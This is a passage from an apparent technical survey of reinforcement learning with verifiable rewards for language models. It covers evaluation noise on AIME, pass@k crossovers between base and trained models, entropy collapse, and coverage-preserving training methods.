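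Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, trace the second result to the usual settings. Momentum averages gradients over roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ updates, where the coefficient $\beta$ determines how quickly old gradients fade. For a simplified problem, they prove that if $\beta$ stays fixed while the learning rate $\eta$ shrinks, the benefit of momentum vanishes faster than the sampling noise that hides it. The remedy is to keep $\eta/(1-\beta)$ constant. For example, a developer who halves the learning rate would raise $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.95, which doubles the number of updates in the average.

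On Qwen2.5-32B, raising AdamW's momentum coefficient above its conventional value improved average validation accuracy by nearly two points. In Hou's experiments on a small model, a poor learning rate lowered accuracy by far more than that. With a limited budget, it makes sense to search for a good learning rate first and adjust momentum afterwards.

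## Judging what the training added

On the tests researchers use most, small gains in accuracy are hard to tell from luck. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so a gain of two percentage points is less than one more correct answer.

### Noise on a 30-question test

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of the 30 questions. The standard deviation of its score in one run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

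or 8.4 points. If two equally good models each take the test once, the standard deviation of the difference is about 12 points, so a ten-point "improvement" can easily be chance. In practice the noise is somewhat smaller, because a model nearly always solves some questions and nearly never solves others. Averaging ten runs reduces the 8.4 points to 2.6.

More runs don't remove the effect of which questions were chosen. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) covers AIME exams from 1983 to 2025, and most models did much worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams than on the others.

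Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of pass@1 ranged from 5 to 15 points. They then varied other settings that papers often leave unstated, including *temperature* and *top-p*. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a low temperature favours likely tokens. Top-p restricts each draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$.

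| Setting changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | 22.2% or 17.7% for the same 7B model |

A developer who tests the old and new models with different setups can measure a gain that didn't come from training. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small tests, a temperature tuned separately for each model, and a length limit that doesn't cut answers off.

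### Published gains, measured again

The same team re-evaluated released models under one setup. The table gives averages over ten runs for AIME and three for MATH-500, with the standard deviation of single runs for AIME. Each group lists its starting model first.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 |
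| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Here Open-RS2 leads its starting model by 2.6 points on AIME 2024, with a standard error of 2.9. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. Most of the other models trained from R1-Distill showed no clear gain.

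Reinforcement learning did better from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not yet learned to imitate a reasoning model. But LIMR and Oat-Zero gained seven to ten points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues read this as overfitting, though leaked test problems could produce the same pattern. The loss of the lead over the same starting model is stronger evidence than lower scores alone, which would prove little because the 2025 exam was hard for most models. Even so, a score near 8% means only two or three correct answers, so a difference would be hard to detect.

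### How a base model can overtake

A gain that persists across repeated tests may mean that the model solves new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it already solved sometimes. Pass@k helps distinguish the two.

On a hypothetical test of ten problems, the base model solves each of the first five 50% of the time, each of the next four 5% of the time, and the last one never. After training, the model solves each of the first five 90% of the time and the other five never.

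| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 45% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% |
| 4 | 54% | 50% |
| 16 | 72% | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who takes the first answer. From four attempts on, the base model reaches more problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossovers in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. To measure pass@k with little noise, they sampled $n$ answers per problem, more than $k$, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed the chance that a random choice of $k$ contains at least one of them:

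$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version on pass@128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 steadily fell. On AIME 2024, a base model solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained version's solutions, as it does to its own typical text.

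Changing the algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained with PPO, GRPO, RLOO, ReMax, REINFORCE++ and DAPO, and on new problems of the same kind, the trained models' pass@1 stayed 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate a stronger model, beat its base model at every $k$, so the test can detect an expansion in what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR does not produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

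Hochlehnert and colleagues saw no consistent loss of variety, but they tested only up to ten attempts. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model shrank from 9.0 points at one attempt to 0.2 at ten, as it would if the starting model were going to overtake it with more attempts.

The conclusion also depends on what "can solve" means. Any model would solve any problem given enough attempts, because no text has probability zero, so a claim about ability should state the number of attempts allowed. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts is of little use without a verifier. Training it to succeed on most attempts is a large practical gain, even if that only sharpens an ability it already had.

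### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Large values of $k$ also reward guessing. A model that guessed uniformly among AIME's 1,000 possible answers would reach a pass@1,024 of

$$1 - 0.999^{1{,}024} \approx 64\%$$

without any mathematics. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this explains much of the crossover. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a success only if the chain of thought (the written reasoning) is correct too. By this measure, the DAPO-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024.

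They also show why training with a verifier that ignores the reasoning can still improve it. Such a verifier judges reasoning imperfectly, like the noisy one described earlier, so the average update favours sound reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. If sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20%, and half the rollouts are sound, their average advantages are $+0.35$ and $-0.35$ with a group-average baseline. This argument establishes the average direction of training, but not whether training helps on problems where sound reasoning never occurs.

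Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked solutions by hand. On GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, especially for AIME, where guessing matters most. Wen and colleagues checked far more answers, but they used a language model with 8 billion parameters as the judge, and it might favour the orderly style that training produces.

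Programming is a cleaner test because a model can't pass a good set of unit tests by guessing, but the evidence is split. Yue and colleagues found the crossover in code as well, while Wen and colleagues cite work by Chen and others in which a trained model kept its lead on recent LiveCodeBench problems.

### Longer and more varied training

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the runs they studied were too short and too narrow. *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and others at NVIDIA (2025), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The team periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model, as was done in R1-Zero's run. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed at every number of attempts tested.

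This is the strongest kind of evidence for new ability, though failure in every attempt doesn't prove that success was impossible. After 128 failures, a true success rate of 2% is still quite plausible. But if the trained model then succeeds on most attempts, training has done much more than reorder a few likely answers. Wen and colleagues cite the same work for new reasoning patterns, but note that its gains came with acknowledged losses in pass@k elsewhere.

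On familiar tasks, short runs mostly raise the chance of solutions that the base model already produces. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards, choosing the most probable token at every step in both tests. The base model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 samples per problem. Formatting changed early, and about 86% of the measured change in the model's internal features occurred in the first 50 steps. Longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning. In *What Broke & Why*, a Qwen3-14B model gained 2.1 points at pass@1 after 200 steps, but the base model was ahead at pass@64.

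A short run can also understate the gains from training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) began training a 7-billion-parameter model with an 8,000-token limit, and the model did worse than before training for the first one to two thousand steps. When the limit doubled, AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps.

More steps alone aren't enough, however. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) extended the training of 3-billion-parameter models from 7,500 to 30,000 steps. Accuracy improved only slightly, and the models kept using the same strategy. ProRL changed both the mixture of tasks and the number of steps, so its result doesn't show which change mattered.

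### Which errors disappear

A more direct approach is to classify the errors and see which kinds training removes. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 150 steps and sampled 16 answers to each MATH-500 problem. The table splits the error rate for single answers sampled at temperature 1 into four parts, in percentage points.

| Source of error | What would remove it | Before | After |
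|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness in sampling | A lower temperature (0.6) | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| Correct answer usually the most common, but not certain | A majority vote | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Correct answer sampled, but outvoted | A verifier | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| Correct answer absent from all 16 | New solutions | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Total | | 61.2 | 48.6 |

All of the improvement came from reducing errors that a user could have reduced without training. On five test sets, the trained model at temperature 0.6 scored within about a point of the base model when the base model always chose its most probable token. Outvoted answers grew by only 1.2 points, about six problems, which could be noise. But on a harder set of competition problems, pass@16 also fell, from 56.7% to 53.7%.

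Some other gains had even simpler causes. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 training steps, mostly because it stopped repeating the question. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 1.0 to 5.5 points, mainly because it learned to finish within the length limit. When Fan forced both the original and trained versions to answer at that limit, the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points.

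The table covers short runs on models with 1.5 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for RLVR in general. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed an even smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 checkpoints on school arithmetic. The model's internal representation of reasoning errors stayed flat, and the only detectable change was concentrated at the final answer. But pass@256 did not fall, so RLVR does not always reduce coverage.

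In other experiments, the reasoning itself improved. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used GPT-4o to classify failed answers and found that planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors, such as miscalculations. In Qwen2.5-7B, only planning and strategy errors fell. On the causal-reasoning tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR made fewer mistakes in deriving probabilities, copying numbers and arithmetic, and the reduction was generally larger than from fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Better planning is more than a formatting improvement, but the base model may sometimes have found the same plans, so error counts alone can't settle the dispute.

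### Why the choices narrow

Maximizing the average reward favours correct answers that are already common. Take a prompt with two correct solutions, A with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.01. As in the three-answer example, the gradient for each solution's logit is

$$p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

where $J$ is the average reward, here 0.31. This gives 0.207 for A and 0.0069 for B. Both become more likely at the expense of wrong answers, but A's logit rises 30 times as fast, and the gap between A and B keeps widening until the wrong answers are gone.

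Sampling makes this worse. A group of 16 rollouts has an 85% chance of containing no B, in which case an update that rewards A lowers the probability of B. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines this bias of finite batches toward answers already sampled.

That accounts for the loss of alternative solutions, but not for the loss of whole problems. For this, Fan considers problems that the model can't yet tell apart. Suppose the usual method gives the right answer to 70% of them, and the other 30% contain a subtle condition that calls for a different answer. If the model gives the usual answer with probability $q$, its average reward is

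$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Moving from $q = 0.7$ to $q = 1$ raises pass@1 from 58% to 70%. It also lowers pass@16 from 99.9% to 70%, and the model no longer samples the correct solutions from which it could learn to recognize the condition.

Entropy measures this narrowing across all of a model's choices. In natural-log units, a small update changes the entropy at one position by approximately

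$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ln \pi,\ \Delta z\big)$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change in each option's logit and the covariance is over the model's own choices. Entropy falls when the options that gain are the ones already likely. In the primes example, the correct 77 starts as the least likely answer, so training first raises the entropy and lowers it only once 77 is the favourite. A good base model is usually right where it is confident, so the fall dominates. *ENVS* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, adds that the losses compound because each update samples from an already narrower model.

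Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the effect on 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, accuracy $R$ closely followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the model and the data. $e^{H}$ is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among, so accuracy rises in a straight line as that number falls toward 1. At zero entropy, the formula puts the ceiling at $b - a$. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

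The close fit doesn't show that lower entropy causes higher accuracy, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* treats causation as an open question. Lower entropy also doesn't explain the whole loss of coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the trained model still had a lower pass@k. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the models with the most severe entropy collapse were also the worst calibrated, meaning that their confidence was the least reliable guide to whether they were right.

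### Training for coverage

Because the covariance drives the fall in entropy, Cui and colleagues restrict updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. *Clip-Cov* drops the gradient for some of these tokens, and *KL-Cov* penalizes changes in their probabilities. The table, from verl's page on the method, gives average accuracy on seven mathematical benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
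|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with DAPO's raised clip limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The larger model gained 6.4 points with KL-Cov, so the ceiling in the entropy formula seems to come from the training recipe rather than the model.

One can also change what the reward measures. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores each set of answers by multiplying the set's average reward by the diversity of its strategies, as judged by a language model. An answer's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

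Suppose the model samples four answers: two correct ones by the same method, a correct one by a second method, and a wrong one by a third. Let the sets be pairs, and let diversity be 1 for two different methods and 0.5 for the same one. The pair of correct answers by the same method scores $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, each pair of correct answers by different methods scores $1 \times 1 = 1$, and each pair with the wrong answer scores $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. The average over all six pairs is 0.67. The correct answer by the second method gets an advantage of $+0.17$, the two by the same method get 0, and the wrong one gets $-0.17$. Ordinary REINFORCE would reinforce all three correct answers equally.

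Orney and colleagues report gains in pass@k of up to 20% on mathematical tests. Because all answers in a set share one score, an unusual wrong answer can also earn a positive advantage. This encourages exploration, but it relies on the judge to distinguish new strategies from unusual errors.

Fan's proposal is to remove the part of the objective that rewards concentration. If $q(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ and $a^*$ is the correct one, then

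$$q(a^*) = \tfrac12\Big(2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2\Big) + \tfrac12 \sum_a q(a)^2$$

The last term is half the chance that two samples agree, whether or not they are right. The expression in brackets is the Brier score, a standard measure of probabilistic forecasts. In the example with the subtle condition, its average is highest at $q = 0.7$, so the less common answer keeps some probability. Fan trains on the Brier score first and adds the last term back near the end of training. In a simulation, this raised pass@16 from 0.866 to 0.978, but Fan has not shown the same gain on a language model.

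*Evolution strategies* leave the token probabilities alone and add random noise to the weights instead. The software tests $N$ altered copies of the model and moves the weights toward the copies that did well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat r_n\, \epsilon_n$$

Here $\epsilon_n$ is the noise for copy $n$ before scaling, and $\hat r_n$ is that copy's normalized reward. This rule is closely related to Williams's, but the random choice is now the whole set of weights, drawn from a normal distribution, and $\epsilon_n$ is proportional to the score of that draw. The rule doesn't require backpropagation.

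*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning (RL) on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, models trained with evolution strategies typically matched RL-trained models at two attempts per problem and did better with more. Given many attempts, the Qwen2.5 base models overtook their RL-trained versions, but not the versions trained with evolution strategies. One likely reason is that evolution strategies favor weights that still work after small random changes, which discourages dependence on a single narrow solution.

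For the larger models, Hayes and colleagues compared their results with checkpoints that other teams had released, so differences in tuning may account for part of the lead. All the tests were in mathematics. Reinforcement learning with a coverage objective, such as Poly-EPO's, would also be a stronger baseline than methods that maximize pass@1.

### Agent tasks and larger models

Ordinary text contains few examples of a model calling tools over many turns, so agent tasks looked like the best place to find abilities that training had added. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of base and finished models on three agent benchmarks, with 128 attempts per task. The researchers gave the base models a *harness*, a simple prompt with lenient rules for reading tool calls. On one benchmark, this raised the base models' average pass@32 from 15% to 49%,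 so much of their apparent inability was due to format.

With enough attempts, the base models usually matched or outperformed the trained ones. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

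Training made the model completely reliable on a quarter of the tasks and unable to solve almost a third. The effect depended heavily on model size. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter base model overtook its trained version after about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter base model still trailed its trained version after 128. A study of small models could therefore miss the loss of coverage entirely.

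The trend with size does not always hold. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a wide lead over their base models up to $k = 16$, and the lead narrowed only for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Sixteen attempts may be too few to see a crossover, and the tasks were different.

Reinforcement learning may not be responsible for the whole loss in Oh and colleagues' comparison, because the finished models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and often preference training, and the team switched off their extended reasoning in the main tests. But coverage also fell when the team applied reinforcement learning alone to a single domain. They reduced the loss by raising the sampling temperature for hard prompts during training and lowering it for easy ones. In two agent environments, the resulting models solved more tasks over repeated attempts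 and were also more accurate on the first attempt.
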